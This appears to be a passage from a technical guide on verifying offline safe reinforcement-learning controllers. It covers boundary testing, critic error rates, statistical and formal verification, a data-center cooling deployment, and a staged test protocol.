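Tests from random starting positions can miss a dangerous area. Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s, between 40 and 200 m from the wall, and the policy fails only from the nearest 2 m of that range. Those 2 m contain 1.25% of the starting positions, so 60 random tests have a 47% chance of missing them. Tests from 40.5, 41 and 42 m would find the fault. The engineer should report these results separately, because combining them with results from easier starts would hide the failures.

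**Errors in the safety value.** The most dangerous error is classifying an infeasible state as feasible. The false-safe rate is the share of infeasible states that the learned region accepts. If the system is simple enough to solve on a grid, the engineer can measure this rate directly, as Wang and Zhang did with their simulated car. The engineer should also report the rate for a narrow band around the boundary, where classification is hardest.

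On larger systems, the engineer can compare the critic's predictions with what happened next. Keswani and colleagues label a step unsafe if a violation occurs at that step or later in the episode. FOCAL's critic missed up to a quarter of the unsafe steps and classified the action as infeasible at 9% to 32% of the safe ones. On two speed-limit tasks, no violation occurred in 20,000 steps, so the test showed that the policy kept the constraint during those steps but couldn't measure whether the critic would recognize an unsafe step.

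The same error rates imply that about 26% of steps were unsafe on AntCircle, where FOCAL's score of 0.76 counts as a pass. On CarCircle, the figure is about 16% of 6,000 steps. If those steps came from 20 episodes of 300 steps each, at least four episodes contained a violation. Yet the main results list a cost of 0.00 for CarCircle, which allows at most one violating step in 60 episodes. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two evaluations probably used different checkpoints or settings. Readers would notice such a discrepancy immediately if papers reported the share of episodes with a violation.

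DSRL's logs contain many violations, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a method would perform when trained on a log with fewer violations. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost for three speed-limited robots. FOCAL's cost stayed at zero, but its return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on the ant task. The retained trajectories still had average costs of 10 to 19. *FAWAC* uses a harder test that removes 90% of the trajectories with costs between 0 and 30, which leaves few safe examples to imitate.

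The test system can change as well. Liu and colleagues list environmental changes and adversarial attacks among the factors that better metrics should cover. At 20 m/s, the braking car travels 2 m during a 0.1 s delay in applying the brakes, so a policy that passes only with instant brakes isn't ready for a real car.

### Statistical verification

In a simulator, the engineer can test the learned region itself by drawing states at random from where $V_h(s) \le 0$, running the policy from each one and counting the violations. If none of 2,995 runs violates the constraint, the engineer can be 95% confident that the policy fails from at most 0.1% of the region, as weighted by the sampling distribution. If maximizing reward leads the policy toward the states it fails from, it will fail more often in use.

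If some runs fail, a stricter cutoff may fix the region. In the earlier example with signed distance and $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting moved the boundary at 20 m/s from 40 m to 35 m. Suppose the engineer samples distances between 35 and 135 m. About 5% of the runs start closer than 40 m and crash, and the estimated $V_h$ at those starts lies between −5 and 0. Accepting only states with $V_h \le -5$ moves the boundary back to 40 m. The engineer then has to test the new region with fresh samples, because the old ones determined the cutoff. This fix is less likely to work with binary labels, which limit how much the cutoff can be tightened.

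The runs must be long enough for an unavoidable violation to happen. A crash alone doesn't show whether the starting state was infeasible or the policy could have avoided it. If a known emergency maneuver prevents a violation from the same starting state, that state was feasible and the policy caused the crash.

### Formal verification

A formal proof covers every state in a region instead of a sample. Let $R$ be the region, $f$ the equation that gives the next state, and $w$ any disturbance within known bounds $W$. The proof needs two facts:

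$$h(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } s \in R, \qquad f(s, \pi(s), w) \in R \ \text{ for every } s \in R,\ w \in W.$$

If both hold, a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it and so stays safe forever.

One way to check infinitely many states is to divide $R$ into boxes and calculate bounds for each box. Take the braking car with distances from 50 to 51 m and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s, and let $R$ be the states with $10d - v^2 \ge 0$. After 0.1 s of full braking, the distance is at least $50 - 2 + 0.025 = 48.025$ m and the speed is at most 19.5 m/s. Therefore

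$$10d' - v'^2 \ \ge\ 480.25 - 380.25 = 100,$$

and every state in the box leads back into $R$. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the box and tries again. For a neural-network policy, it also has to bound the network's output over each box, which usually makes the bounds looser.

Like the grid solvers described earlier, this method works only for systems with few state variables. Stochastic policies, such as those of FISOR and FOCAL, are also harder to verify because they can choose many different actions in the same state. It may be easier to verify the filter than the policy. If every action that the filter accepts leads back into $R$, the policy can propose any action. The proof must also cover the fallback for states where no proposal passes.

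A bigger problem for offline learning is that the proof requires the true $f$, or a model with reliable error bounds. A proof about a model fitted to the log covers only that model. The log doesn't always contain enough information to determine $f$ or bound the model's error. In the earlier example, two cars with different brakes had identical logs, so the missing information has to come from physics, a manufacturer's specification or a brake test. Liu and colleagues listed safety certification among the field's open problems in 2023, and none of the three methods compared above provides a certificate for its trained policy.

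### Evidence from data-center cooling

Some of the best evidence from real operation comes from data center cooling. A data center must keep the air entering its servers below a set temperature, but running the fans faster than necessary wastes electricity. The system changes over minutes, so operators usually have time to step in.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on the historical records of a commercial data center in China. The state has about 80 variables, mostly sensor readings, and the controller sets the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units. The researchers observed no temperature violation over more than 2,000 hours in 2024. For each unit of energy the servers consumed, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under the existing controllers.

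The method doesn't learn a feasible region. Its reward includes a penalty for each temperature sensor, proportional to

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T - \rho}\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the limit. The expression is 0.05 at 3 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 2 °C above it. The controller therefore gets a warning before the limit, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty. The deployment is a success for offline learning with a soft penalty, and it doesn't test the methods that learn a safety value.

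The operator cautiously expanded the new controller's authority from four units to six and finally to all of them, while the old controllers ran the rest. In the main energy comparison, the periods with all units under the new controller lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other.

If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 28 days. The 79 hours of full control in that comparison, taken alone, are consistent with a rate as high as one every 26 hours. The two existing controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in a 14-day test of each. The result is therefore an energy saving without a visible loss of safety. Part of the largest saving may come from the season, because the full-control periods were in October and November and the baseline was in May.

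Zhan and colleagues also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could risk overheating. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their method had no violations, and they report that it outperformed every baseline, including FISOR. FISOR controlled real equipment in this test, but six hours per load is too short to learn much about rare violations.

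Other operators have used learned controllers for cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two facilities, which saved about 9% and 13% of energy. It lists evaluation and constraint satisfaction among the main difficulties. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its controller in a simulator because online learning could overheat equipment or breach service requirements. The simulator also supplies conditions the data centers haven't experienced yet.

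Correcting unsafe actions may work better than penalizing them. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that starts from imitation and corrects unsafe actions before carrying them out. It had far fewer thermal violations than a controller that relied on a reward penalty, and still saved substantial power.

### A test protocol

An engineer with a trained policy could proceed as follows:

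1. **Set the pass mark before testing.** Choose one trained policy, define $h$ and the episode length, and decide what violation rate is tolerable. A robot that runs 1,000 episodes a year and may fail about once a year needs a rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean episodes to support.
2. **Check the region on held-out logs.** Compare the safety value with held-out crashes and long safe runs, as described earlier. This costs nothing and can rule out a bad policy before anyone builds a test.
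3. **Run the full number of episodes in a simulator.** Draw the starting states from the conditions expected in use. Report the share of episodes with a violation, its upper confidence limit and the worst violation. If the policy fails and needs retraining, start the count again with new episodes.
4. **Test the boundary separately.** Start from states just inside the learned region at several speeds or loads. After each failure, repeat the run with a known emergency maneuver to find out whether the region or the policy was wrong.
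5. **Make the system worse.** Add a delay of one control step, weaken the actuators by 10% and add sensor noise. If a small change causes violations, enlarge the safety margin and return to step 3.
6. **Run the policy on the real system without giving it control.** Record the actions it would have taken and how often the filter rejects them. This can't show what those actions would have caused, but it reveals whether the real states resemble the training data.
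7. **Hand over control in stages.** Begin with a few units, low speeds or light loads, and keep a fallback that doesn't use the learned networks. Calculate the confidence limit for each stage on its own, since clean hours with four cooling units say little about control of all eleven.
8. **Keep counting after deployment.** Log every violation, near miss and use of the fallback. Return control to the old system after any violation, and repeat the tests after a change in equipment or operating conditions.

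If even one violation would be unacceptable, steps 1 to 8 aren't enough. The engineer needs either a proof based on a trustworthy dynamics model or an independent protection system, such as an emergency brake that engages at a distance calculated from the car's tested stopping power.
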